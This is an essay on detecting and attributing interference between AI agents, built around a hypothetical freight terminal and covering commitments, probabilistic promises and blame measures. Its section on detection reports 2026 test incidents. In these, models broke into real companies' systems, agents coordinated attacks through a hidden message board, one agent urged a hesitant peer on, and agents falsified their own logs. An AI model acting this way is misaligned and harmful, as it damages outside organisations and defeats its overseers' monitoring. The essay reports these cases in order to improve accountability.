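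Later work made the approach more practical. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied it to large, randomly generated worlds using a single random goal. Krakovna's follow-up, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), rewards an agent for remaining able to do other tasks later. But all these methods protect A's own abilities, so B benefits only when A happens to need the same things B does.

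Alamdari and colleagues put the other agents into the formula. When the acting agent finishes in state s′, it receives an extra reward, which apart from discounting is:

α × Σ P(V) × V(s′)

Each V is a guess about how well others can expect to do from a given state, P(V) is the probability that the guess is right, and α is a "caring coefficient". A second version replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, to discourage harm without rewarding help. A third version uses the worst case among the guesses.

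One experiment used a variant of the method for agents that act at the same time. Two agents needed the only key to a workshop. A selfish first agent left with the key and scored −24, while the second could not finish and scored −123. Returning the key lowered the first agent's score by 1 point and raised the second's by 90, so the first agent returned it once α, the weight it gave the second agent's score relative to its own, exceeded 1/90. When α exceeded 1, the first agent let the second use the key first, which lowered its own score by 8 points and raised the other's by 8. If the key is common property, non-interference requires the first agent to return it, but letting the second agent go first is generosity that non-interference doesn't require.

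A high coefficient can also hurt bystanders. In another example, an agent that cared a lot about Alice's flowers fenced off her garden, so Bob had to take a longer path. If Bob had a right of way, the agent would have protected Alice by interfering with Bob.

Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may do harm and then offset it with an equal amount of good. It may also delay finishing to postpone the penalty, though they prove that this cannot happen under certain conditions. They do not explain how to obtain realistic guesses about what others value, or how to compare agents whose rewards are on different scales.

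Their version closest to non-interference asks only whether another agent can still start its task. The restatement by Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, has a robot chef in a shared kitchen that should not finish the milk if others may need it. The extra reward becomes:

α × Σ P(I) × 1(s′ in I)

I is the set of states from which another agent can start a particular task, P(I) is the probability that it will try to, and the last factor is 1 if s′ belongs to that set and 0 otherwise. Suppose A thinks it 90 per cent likely that B will want to unload at ten, and α is 50. A then loses 45 points if it ends in a state where B can't unload, so it will leave the hold alone unless the slot is worth more than that. Unfortunately, A also loses 45 points if it beats B in an auction. A designer could include only tasks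 for which B has a registered claim, but that would again require the list of entitlements.

### Prohibition, law or promise

The managers must also decide what form the rule should take. A general prohibition such as "do not disturb other agents" is easy to write. Xie and colleagues tried one, adding a sentence to the agents' instructions that asked them to avoid affecting existing processes or workloads. Deliberate interference fell by about seven percentage points, to 49.9 per cent. A rule this general also leaves the record-keeper to decide afterwards what counts as disturbing someone, and the owner of the accused agent is likely to disagree.

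In the 1990s, Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz developed a more exact kind of rule, the social law, which forbids every agent in a system to take certain actions in certain circumstances. The designers fix it in advance, as a traffic code fixes which side of the road to drive on. A useful law must also leave each agent able to reach its own goals, provided the others obey. "No agent may release another agent's hold before it expires" could be such a law at the terminal. If holds never expired, it would not be useful, because a few agents could hold every slot for ever.

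A law protects B from an agent that connected an hour ago, without any negotiation. But it suits needs that all the agents share. Suppose B's lorry carries vaccines and needs the only power socket between two bays, and A's lorries use the other bay. B could ask A for a maintenance commitment, a promise to keep a condition in place. Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, in *Maintenance of Social Commitments in Multiagent Systems*, write such a promise as:

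S(x, y, l, m, d)

The provider x promises the recipient y that once condition l holds, x will maintain condition m until condition d holds. Here A is the provider and B is the recipient, l is B paying a fee, m is the socket being free for B's lorry, and d is the lorry leaving. The notation has no term for a probability or a clock time.

Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2014), in *Maintenance Commitments and Goals*, object that earlier researchers treated such a promise as one that m would always hold, which leaves no room for m to fail and be restored. In their account, when m fails, the promise enters a state called "sustain" while the provider works to restore m, and returns to normal when the provider succeeds. The provider violates the promise if it can't restore m, or if it cancels after l has come true. Their main example is an engine manufacturer that promises an airline to keep an engine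 running until the contract expires. If the engine fails and the manufacturer repairs it, the promise remains in force.

A provider adopts a recovery goal when it believes that m has failed, and a preventive goal when it believes that m still holds but will fail unless it acts. If one of A's drivers has plugged into the socket, A recovers by telling the driver to unplug. If A sees that a lorry due at eleven will need power, it prevents the failure by sending the lorry to another bay. Recovery may be enough for a lawn or an engine, but not for vaccines, which stay spoiled once they have warmed up.

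This account needs two changes before the terminal can use it for a non-interference record. First, the commitment must be narrower. The manufacturer has to repair the engine whatever stopped it, but A's promise not to interfere would cover only what A and its lorries do, so A does not break it if a third company's driver takes the socket. Second, the terminal should take lapses from its own logs. In the 2014 version, a commitment enters the "sustain" state only when the provider believes there is a problem. The recipient can complain, but its belief does not change the commitment's state, so an agent that never noticed its lapses would appear to have none. Telang and colleagues prove that goals and commitments will come to fit together if, among other assumptions, every agent keeps pursuing them, but the theory is untested on working agents.

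Some ways of ending a promise should not count against the provider. Under Kalia and colleagues' rules for updating trust, B should trust the provider, A, less if A cancels after B has paid, but not if A cancels before B pays or if B releases A from the promise.

### A specimen entry

For ordinary bookings, the managers can use entitlement as the test, the law about holds as the rule, and the calendar as the only source of claims. They should record B's loss separately, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. The entry for the morning when A took B's slot might look like this:

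| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | A |
| Rule | No agent may release another agent's hold before it expires |
| Claim | B's hold on the 10:00 slot, placed at 8:40 and due to expire at 9:30 |
| Could A see the claim? | Yes, the calendar showed the owner and the expiry time |
| Exposure | At 9:05, A wanted the slot while the hold was live |
| Action | A released the hold and booked the slot |
| Lapse | Began at 9:05; A did not restore the hold |
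| Verdict | Interference |
| B's loss | B's lorry unloaded at 14:50 instead of 10:00 |
| A's explanation | A took the hold for an abandoned one; this does not change the verdict |

If A had restored the hold at 9:06, the verdict would be the same, but the entry would show a lapse of one minute and probably no loss. B would have lost something only if its software had checked the calendar during that minute and turned the driver back. The 31 occasions that quarter when A left a live hold alone also need entries, with "none" under action and lapse. Auctions that A won fairly and holds that B allowed to expire need no entry.

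## What a promise not to interfere tells the agent relying on it

Suppose A agrees to keep the power socket free for B's vaccine lorry. To plan around this promise, B needs to know how likely A is to keep it, and until what time. If there is a one-in-ten chance that A will plug something in before ten o'clock, B may still send the lorry, but it will want to know how late it could find out that the socket is taken. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Modeling Probabilistic Commitments for Maintenance Is Inherently Harder than for Achievement*, included both the probability and the time in the promise and asked how well a recipient can plan around it. They concluded that a promise to leave something alone is harder to use than a promise to bring something about, even if the provider keeps both equally well. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2023), in *Risk-aware analysis for interpretations of probabilistic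 achievement and maintenance commitments*, tried more ways of interpreting a promise and tested promises that agents might plausibly choose.

### Two promises that look alike

The provider alone controls a condition u, which is either on or off, and the recipient needs it on. The provider names a time T and a probability p. In an achievement commitment, the condition starts off:

P(u is on at time T | u is off at the start) ≥ p

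In a maintenance commitment, it starts on:

P(u is on at time T | u is on at the start) ≥ p

If one of A's lorries is using the socket, A could make an achievement commitment to free it by ten with 90 per cent probability. If the socket is already free, A could make a maintenance commitment to leave it free until ten with the same probability. Zhang and colleagues assume that the condition changes at most once, so a socket that is still free at ten has been free all along. The maintenance formula therefore covers the whole period, although it specifies the socket's state only at ten.

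For the provider, the two formulas are almost the same constraint, differing only in the starting position. The provider looks for the plan that brings it the most reward among those the promise allows. A plan is allowed if the probabilities of all the situations at time T in which the socket is free add up to at least p. Yet according to Zhang and colleagues, earlier projects had found it much harder to coordinate around maintenance than around achievement, and researchers had assumed that the provider's planning was the hard part.

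The recipient has to plan for every moment up to T, but the promise gives it a probability for only one of them. It also knows that the chance of finding the socket free can only rise over time under an achievement commitment and can only fall under a maintenance commitment, but it has to guess the probabilities at the other moments.

A natural, cautious guess is that the condition will be on for as little time as the promise allows. For an achievement commitment, the condition would then come on exactly at T with probability p, and otherwise not at all. For a maintenance commitment, it would go off at the first step with probability 1 − p, and otherwise stay on until T and then go off.

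With a 90 per cent promise, B would therefore start by allowing for a 10 per cent chance that A takes the socket immediately. If the socket is still free after the first minute, B would feel certain of it until ten, even though the guess was supposed to be cautious.

### A gate at the end of a corridor

Zhang and colleagues show the consequences using a corridor of cells numbered 0 to 14. The recipient starts in cell 5, has 15 steps, and earns a point for every step it spends at either end. The provider controls a gate between cells 0 and 1. If the gate is always open, the recipient reaches cell 0 in 5 steps and earns 10 points. If the gate is always closed, it has to walk 9 steps to cell 14 and earns 6.

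Suppose first that the gate is closed and the provider promises, with certainty, to open it by step 9. The cautious recipient expects the gate to open at step 9 and no earlier, in which case it would reach cell 0 at step 10. It can reach cell 14 at step 9, so it walks right. The provider opens the gate at step 4. By then the recipient is in cell 9, and cell 14 is still closer, so it carries on and earns 6 points. If it had known the gate would open at step 4, it would have gone left and earned 10.

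The loss of 4 points is the most that caution can cost here. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any achievement commitment that meets their assumptions:

loss ≤ (value if the gate is always open) − (value if the gate is always closed)

The loss is what the best plan would have earned, given what the provider actually does, minus what the recipient's plan earned. The limit holds because the recipient's plan never does worse than the recipient expected. If the gate opens early, the recipient can use it or carry on as though it were still closed.

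Now suppose that the gate starts open and the provider makes a maintenance commitment until step 7, but with a probability of zero. The gate will actually close at step 6. A recipient that walked straight to cell 0 would be there by step 5 and earn 10 points. This is what the cautious one does:

| Step | Cell | Gate | What the recipient does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | Open | Expects the gate to close at once and steps right |
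| 1 | 6 | Open | Now expects it to stay open until step 7 and turns back |
| 6 | 1 | Closes | Turns round again for cell 14, which is 13 steps away |
| 15 | 10 | Closed | Runs out of time and has earned nothing |

It would not have reached cell 14 until step 19. The loss is 10 points, well over the limit of 4 that applies to achievement. The worst moment for the gate to close is just before the recipient goes through, because the recipient has already spent its time getting there. The cautious guess excludes that moment.

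The recipient would have done better to ignore the gate and walk right from the start, which would have earned it 6 points whatever the provider did. Zhang and colleagues use this fact in their proofs. It means a recipient can always keep its loss within the limit by disregarding a maintenance commitment, but the promise is then worthless to it. In 2023 they tried five ways of using such a promise, found that each could lead to a loss above the limit, and said they believed no safe way existed, though they had not proved it.

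A provider can close the gate at a bad time without malice. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, for any single closing time the promise allows, some provider would choose it simply by pursuing its own interests. Their example is a provider that walks down its own corridor towards a reward and changes the gate when it passes a certain cell. This provider has still kept its promise, because they count a probabilistic promise as kept if the provider's plan gave the condition the promised probability, whether or not the condition came about.

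### Stronger promises

An agent that makes a promise of probability zero has promised nothing, and a sensible recipient might well disregard it. The 2023 article uses a slightly different corridor and replaces zero with a tiny positive probability, which hardly answers the objection.

The problem extends much further, as the original corridor shows. Let the promise until step 7 have probability p. The cautious recipient expects to learn at step 1 whether the gate has closed. If it steps right first, it expects 6 points if the gate closes and 8 if not, an average of 6 + 2p. If it steps left first, it expects 4 or 10, an average of 4 + 6p. It therefore steps right whenever p is below a half, which exposes it to the same trap. Suppose p is 0.4 and the provider closes the gate at step 6 in the other 60 per cent of cases. The recipient then earns 8 points in 40 per cent of cases and nothing in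 the rest, an average of 3.2. It could have earned 10 by walking straight to the gate or 6 by ignoring it.

When p is above a half, the cautious recipient goes straight to the gate. At worst, the gate closes at step 3 or 4 and leaves it with nothing, so it earns at least 10p points on average. This minimum is lower than the 6 points for ignoring the gate only if p is below 0.6, and then by less than a point. With a 90 per cent promise, the recipient averages at least 9, and no other plan would do better against a gate that closes at step 4. In this corridor, a strong promise is safe to rely on if the recipient cares only about its average score. A recipient delivering a lorry full of vaccines might care more about the one time in ten when the gate closes.

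Recipients that read a promise in other ways can also lose more than the limit for achievement at moderate probabilities. Zhang and colleagues searched many versions of a ten-cell corridor, varying the starting cell, promises and rewards. One recipient assumed that the gate was equally likely to close at every step. Under a 10 per cent promise, it lost 3.3 points, when the limit would have been 3. Another assumed that the gate would close at whatever time made its best plan worth least. Under a 30 per cent promise, it lost 14.9 points, when the limit would have been 12.

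These are worst cases, chosen to show that the limit can fail. To test more ordinary promises, Zhang and colleagues generated 2,500 random provider-recipient pairs in each of four settings. The provider always had some reason to prefer the condition off. The two agents then adopted the promise that was best for the provider, the recipient, or the two together. The table gives the recipient's average loss as a percentage of the difference between an always-open and an always-closed gate, with the range across the four settings.

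| Promise chosen to suit | Achievement, cautious guess | Maintenance, cautious guess | Maintenance, steady chance of closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider | 0.01–0.21 | 6.31–22.66 | 1.80–9.47 |
| Both together | 0.01–0.27 | 0.68–4.00 | 0.45–7.56 |
| The recipient | 0.01–0.40 | 0.01–1.74 | 0.01–0.02 |

The cautious recipient lost almost nothing with achievement commitments. With maintenance commitments, it lost little when it got the terms it wanted but a substantial amount when the provider did. The two sides usually want different terms. For promises to establish a condition, *Efficient Querying for Cooperative Probabilistic Commitments* (2020) explains that recipients generally gain when the condition is promised sooner and with higher probability, while providers prefer to promise it later and with lower probability because this constrains them less. B should therefore worry less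 about interpreting A's promise if it can get A to promise what B needs.

Even the 22.66 per cent average is well within the limit, so the theorem is no reason to expect disaster from a typical maintenance commitment. But the recipient has no single rule that it can confidently apply to every such promise.

### Looking for a better guess

Zhang and colleagues looked for such a rule in their 2020 experiments. In the corridor, now with 30 steps, they tried promises lasting until step 5, 7 or 10, with every possible time for the gate to change. They compared four recipients. The first made the cautious guess, and the second guessed optimistically that the condition would be on for as long as possible. The third guessed that the gate would change when this would hurt its best plan most. The fourth worked out a plan for each possible time, calculated how badly each plan could go wrong, and picked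 the one with the smallest worst-case loss.

For achievement, the cautious guess did about as well as the two elaborate ones, which take far more computation. For maintenance, the elaborate guesses did better overall than the two simple ones, but none was reliably best. When the researchers repeated the test in a shorter corridor in 2023, however, the guess with the smallest worst-case loss was among the worst for maintenance. The optimistic guess had the lowest average loss there, but it was the worst overall in the tests with random providers. A recipient that chose its rule based on one of these tests could easily do badly in another.

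In Gate Control, the second environment in the 2020 paper, the provider moves around a ring of four cells. Each time it enters one of them, the gate may change, with probability one half. In the maintenance version, the provider earns its reward in the opposite cell, so it can reach the reward without affecting the gate, though it may have to choose the right direction around the ring. The recipient loses 0.1 points per step and gets 1 point for reaching its goal. Zhang and colleagues varied the provider's starting cell and whether the gate could change on odd steps, even steps or both, which produced 12 patterns of behaviour. As before, the cautious guess did well for achievement, but no guess was reliable for maintenance.

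One change that did help was for the provider to tell the recipient the probability that the gate would be in the right state at step 1 and halfway to T, as well as at T. The recipient then applied the cautious guess between those times. This greatly reduced its losses for maintenance and had less effect for achievement, where there was less to gain.

In the original corridor, the gate is certain to be open at steps 1 and 3 and certain to be closed by step 7. If the provider states all of this, the cautious recipient assumes that the gate will close at step 4, just as the recipient would reach it. It therefore walks right and earns 6 points instead of nothing. To earn 10, it needs to know that the gate will be open at step 4. The most useful times for the provider to talk about therefore depend on the recipient's plans. B should ask A about half past nine if that is when its lorry will need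 to plug in.

Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek (2020), in *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction*, offer more general support for adding detail. They study an agent that plans with an approximate model of how everyone else affects its surroundings, and they prove that:

loss ≤ 2 × h² × R × ε

Here h is the number of steps, R is the largest reward or penalty in any one step, and ε is the agent's largest error in predicting the others' influence at any step. Better predictions at every step lower the maximum loss the formula guarantees, but that maximum is very loose. In the 15-step corridor it is 450ε, while the recipient can hardly lose more than 10 points, so the formula is useful only if the recipient can predict the gate to within about one percentage point at every step. In experiments, though, Congeduti and colleagues found that estimates of the prediction error correlated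 well with the actual loss.

### What the extra detail costs the provider

A provider that promises only the state at time T can act as it likes until then. This freedom is useful to a provider that is still learning about its work. *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Singh and Durfee, 2017) illustrates this with an agent that can be in either of two locations. The agent starts in the first and has promised to be there at the end. One action earns 2 points per step in the first location and 3 in the second. Another action has an unknown reward in each location, which the agent can discover only by trying it.

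Suppose the unknown action pays 1 point in the first place and 4 in the second, and the agent has 10 steps. Moving takes a step and pays nothing. If the agent goes straight to the second place, tries the action there and returns at the last moment, it earns 32 points. If it has also promised to be in the first place at step 5, it has to make an extra round trip and earns at most 24. If it can never leave, it earns at most 20. Before it has tried the action, the agent can't say where it will want to be at step 5, so it may not be able to give an honest probability without first giving up some of its freedom.

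A at the terminal is in a similar position. It may be willing to promise that the socket will probably be free until ten, but not to say how likely it is to be free at nine and at half past nine, because that depends on which lorries arrive. The Gate Control experiment measured only what the recipient gained from the extra figures. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues left open for future research which times a promise should cover and what burden this would place on the provider.

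Their results also assume that there is one condition, either on or off, that it changes at most once, that only the provider can change it, and that the recipient never does better with it off. They further assume that once T has passed, the provider behaves as the cautious guess predicts, and in the 2023 version that it does no better than it promised. The socket fits this description only if A never unplugs its lorry again. Even a one-minute lapse that A corrects changes the condition twice. Zhang and colleagues suggest treating such cases as a series of alternating achievement and maintenance commitments, but they analysed each kind only on its own. They tested their work only in small simulations with agents that planned by calculation, so we don't yet know how people or today's AI agents would read the same promises.

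### When the breaches happen

Reputation systems commonly reduce a history of promises to the share that an agent kept, which leaves out when the broken promises were broken. Suppose two providers in the corridor each promise to keep the gate open until step 7, and each do so 55 per cent of the time. When they fail, one closes the gate at step 1 and the other at step 4. A recipient that heads straight for the gate earns 10 points if the gate stays open, 4 if it closes at step 1, because there is still time to turn round, and nothing if it closes at step 4. On average, the recipient earns 7.3 points with the early closer and 5.5 with the late one. Ignoring the gate earns 6, so the recipient should rely only on the early closer, even though both providers kept the same share of their promises.

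Cloud computing has a real case of this kind. Google rents out cheap machines that it may take back at any time and always takes back within 24 hours. Kadupitiya, Jadhao and Sharma (2019), in *Modeling The Temporally Constrained Preemptions of Transient Cloud VMs*, ran 870 of them and recorded how long each lasted. Google took many back in the first three hours, few for a long time after that, and most of the rest near the deadline. Kadupitiya and colleagues calculated that a 10-hour job on a new machine would lose about half an hour to interruptions on average, compared with about two hours if Google had spread the interruptions evenly over the 24 hours. Google takes back every machine in both cases. It breaks no promise by doing so, but a customer has the same planning problem as B.

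Knowing the timing also helped customers schedule jobs. A six-hour job that starts on a machine more than 18 hours old is bound to fail, but a scheduler that treats the risk as constant will start it there anyway. A scheduler that used the pattern moved such jobs to new machines and halved the chance of failure for all but the shortest and longest jobs. Even when Kadupitiya and colleagues gave it the pattern for the wrong type of machine, failures rose by less than 2 per cent. This suggests that a non-interference record could be useful even if it showed only roughly whether an agent's breaches tend to come early or late.

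AI agents may also show this pattern. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports that some models obeyed prohibitions less and less as a session went on but still met positive requirements. However, the rules concerned formatting and were not promises to anyone.

Holiday rental platforms already charge hosts more for breaking a promise close to check-in. Under Airbnb's *Host Cancellation Policy* (2023), a host who cancels a confirmed booking pays 10 per cent of its price if check-in is more than 30 days away, 25 per cent if it is between 30 days and 48 hours away, and 50 per cent of the price of the nights not stayed if it is closer than that. Bookabach's *Host Cancellations Policy* has the same steps and adds a fee of up to 100 per cent for cancelling at or after check-in. Airbnb's public badge for good hosts, however,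 does not reflect timing. *What's required to be a Superhost* lists a cancellation rate below 1 per cent among its requirements, but does not distinguish early cancellations from late ones. A guest who sees the badge learns that the host rarely cancels, but not whether a cancellation would leave time to find another room.

An early breach is less harmful only if the recipient learns of it. In the corridor, the recipient can see the gate at every step. At the terminal, B relies on A's promise partly to avoid repeated checking, and if it never checks, it will discover an early breach no sooner than a late one. Airbnb requires hosts who can't honour a booking to cancel in good time so that guests can change their plans. The terminal could likewise require any agent that breaks a promise to tell the recipient at once, and could record whether the agent did so.

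In their entry for the lost ten o'clock slot, the managers should also record when B found out. If B learns at 9:05 that its hold has gone, it may be able to book another slot or turn the lorry back, but if it learns only when the driver reaches the yard, A might as well have released the hold at ten.

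## Detecting interference and finding who caused it

When A fails to book a slot, its owner soon notices, because a lorry has nowhere to go. When A succeeds by releasing B's hold, A's owner has no reason to complain, and B may not realise that another agent was involved. B might assume the hold expired or the terminal's software lost it. So an agent with few complaints against it may have behaved well, or it may have harmed companies that blamed their losses on bad luck.

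### Noticing the harm

In 2026, several AI companies discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In a typical test, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden text. A break-in can go unnoticed just as interference can, although it doesn't count as interference here if it leaves the owner's plans undisturbed.

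Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what the company found in July when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. Its instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the tests, had left a connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it within about an hour, and the model then entered a security company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application and stopped when it concluded the company was real.

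Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The company's own review also missed an incident. In August, while assembling records for an outside investigator, Anthropic found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems in January.

In OpenAI's case, the intrusion was first noticed by the victim, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face uses language models to sort through its security signals, and in July this turned up signs of an intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that a system of AI agents had gained access to internal datasets and credentials, and that the company did not know which model the agents were running on. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether its own data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI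 told Hugging Face that the agents were probably its own.

OpenAI had already missed several signs. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but the team on call advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal service. Several people had seen part of the problem, but the leaders in charge of the response did not understand what the messages meant.

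Outsiders may not learn of interference even after the responsible company does. Google learned at the end of July that its Gemini models had broken into three companies' systems in May, but it considered public disclosure unnecessary, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It confirmed the incidents in September, after a newspaper had reported them. The models reportedly retrieved no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Google had been one of the only AI labs without a disclosed security lapse (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*), so for about seven weeks its silence made it look safer than competitors that had reported theirs.

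The terminal's managers can detect interference without waiting for complaints, because the calendar records both the claims and the actions. A program can compare every release with the hold's owner and expiry time, and list each live hold that another agent released, even if B suspects nothing. Monitoring can also work where nobody has listed the claims. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents it was testing had acted against real people and organisations when its security team saw unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, according to its *Incident Report*.

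A log is only useful if it identifies the agent. OpenAI had given many of its test environments the same login for one internal service, so the login alone could not show which agent had used the service. The managers should also keep the log where booking agents can't alter it. Some of the OpenAI agents falsified parts of their own activity records, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises an inquiry by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research.

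Reports from affected agents add information missing from the log, such as the hours B's driver spent in the yard. But B can report only what it notices, and a competitor of A might invent a complaint. The managers can check the log when they receive a complaint, but should be slow to record it as a finding if the log doesn't support it.

The managers can also stage opportunities to interfere. For example, they could place the terminal's own hold on a popular slot and see whether A releases it. No driver depends on that hold, and the managers know exactly when A had the opportunity and what it did. They can test their monitoring in the same way. If staff release 50 test holds and the monitoring detects 40, it probably catches about 80 per cent of real cases.

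Anthropic staged a test modelled on the Mythos 5 incident, using an exercise that could not be solved within the permitted area. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30 per cent. Results depend on the test's set-up as well as the model. When OpenAI repeated its own test with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

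### Tracing it to an agent

On 19 July, an alert showed OpenAI a problem on its own network, but nothing in it pointed to Hugging Face. The two companies made the connection the next day by comparing what they had found. OpenAI had found login credentials for Hugging Face among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, and had also found the same account and the address of an OpenAI server.

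That established whose agents had done it. Identifying which agent caused a harm is harder when several contributed. The usual test is counterfactual: whether the harm would have happened if the agent had not acted. This gives a clear result for B's lost slot, but stranger results when two agents act at once.

Suppose B's vaccine lorry is plugged into a circuit that can power one more lorry. A and a third agent, C, each plug one in at the same moment, the power fails, and the vaccines warm up. The power would have stayed on if either A or C had not plugged in, so by the counterfactual test each of them caused the loss. Now suppose the circuit can power only B's lorry. Either A's lorry or C's would have been enough to cut the power, so the vaccines would still have been ruined if only one of them had plugged in. By the same test, neither A nor C caused the loss, although each did something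 that was dangerous by itself.

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with this by giving causes a degree of responsibility:

responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

An agent's responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that agent. The best-known example is an election between two candidates. If the winner gets 6 votes out of 11, any one supporter could have reversed the result, so k is 0 and each supporter's responsibility is 1. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five other voters would have to switch before any one supporter could reverse the result, so k is 5 and each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

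On the circuit that fails only when both lorries plug in, A and C each have a responsibility of 1. On the circuit that either could overload, each has a responsibility of 1/2, because the other would have to unplug before the outcome depended on it. That is the wrong way round if responsibility is supposed to measure bad conduct, since plugging in was much more reckless in the second case. Chockler and Halpern have a separate measure, blame, which takes account of what the agent believed when it acted. It is the average responsibility the agent would have, weighted by how likely it thought each situation was. Suppose A thought there was a 5 per cent chance that C would plug in:

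| | Power fails only if both plug in | Power fails if either plugs in |
|---|---|---|
| Would the power have stayed on without A's lorry? | Yes | No |
| A's responsibility | 1 | 1/2 |
| A's blame | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 | 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 1/2 = 0.975 |

Blame separates the two cases sensibly, but to assign it the managers would have to know what A expected C to do, and A has a reason to say it expected nothing.

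The calculation also treats the agents' actions as fixed. But C may have plugged in because it saw A do so, in which case removing A also removes C. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) study agents that act over many steps, each seeing only part of the situation. They found that well-known definitions of a cause can pick out the wrong actions in such settings, and proposed a definition that accounts for how one agent's action depends on another's. They also argue that a method for assigning responsibility should consider whether an agent could manipulate its own share.

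*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021), an earlier paper by the same researchers, compares ways of dividing up a team's losses. One is the Shapley value, which adds the agents one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each its average contribution to the harm. When the power fails only if both lorries plug in, whichever agent comes second adds all the harm, so A and C get half each. The shares always add up to the whole loss, but an agent that improves its behaviour can end up with a larger share, which is a poor incentive. The Banzhaf index can assign more blame than there was harm. The researchers' own method avoids both faults but leaves some of the harm unassigned. A record-keeper might accept that, since leaving a loss unexplained is less unfair than blaming the wrong agent for it.

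#### Many agents, or one model

The attack on Hugging Face shows what these methods would face in a real case. Greenblatt reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. One agent found and shared credentials, which others used to go further. Another agent hesitated because the task did not cover attacks on an outside company, but carried on when a fellow agent messaged it "GO". The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. No single agent did all of this.

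If any one agent had been missing, another could probably have taken over its part, so almost none of them would count as a cause under the counterfactual test. With hundreds of possible replacements, most agents would have only a tiny responsibility under Chockler and Halpern's formula. Responsibility is easier to assign to models than to individual agents. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity, and one unreleased OpenAI model was behind most of the rest. Without that model, there would have been little or no attack. But some of its copies refused to take part, and the model's record should include those refusals.

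The incidents at Irregular raise a similar question about people and models. Kerns writes that the details of Google's case "point to human error". According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta also attributed an incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular, which had given a Meta model internet access. The model then exploited a weakness in a third party's service. Irregular replied that this was the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed and that the model had not escaped the test environment.

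These explanations may be correct, but the models are still responsible. The harm required both an open connection and models that attacked someone through it, so each has a responsibility of 1, as in the circuit that fails only when both lorries plug in. In another case, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the UK institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access when the model took its unauthorised actions. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that models took 19 actions aimed at hacking third parties during the UK tests.

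#### Asking a language model to find the culprit

Long logs take people a long time to read, so researchers have tried using language models to read them instead. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Shaokun Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected logs of failed tasks from 127 teams of language-model agents. People marked the decisive error in each log, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. On this dataset, called Who and When, the best method identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in 14.2 per cent, while some methods did worse than random guessing.

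A counterfactual approach did better. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) has a language model infer why a step went wrong, propose a correction and predict what would have happened next. On logs from automatically designed teams, it found the right step in 47 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent for a simpler method. On logs from a team designed by people, the figures were 29 and 12 per cent. Both papers are from 2025, and today's stronger models may well do better.

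Interference between companies is probably harder to trace than these failures. All the agents in Who and When worked for one team on one task, and the investigator had the complete log. The terminal's managers would have the calendar's log but not the agents' reasoning, which belongs to the agents' separate owners.

### Deciding whether it was a breach

Once the managers know that A released B's hold, they know that A broke the rule, because the rule against releasing live holds has no exceptions. It is harder to judge whether A broke a promise that has a probability attached. If A promised to leave the power socket free with 90 per cent probability and one of its lorries is using it when B arrives, A may have broken its promise, or this may be the one time in ten that the promise allowed for.

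Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh, who also worked on the corridor experiments, think the managers should look at how A decided what to do. In *On the Trustworthy Fulfillment of Commitments*, they compare the agent to a doctor. A doctor who follows proper standards of care has done what the patient was entitled to, even if the treatment fails. Likewise, as in the corridor experiments, an agent keeps a commitment if its policy gives at least the promised probability of success. A policy is a plan that specifies an action for every situation the agent might meet.

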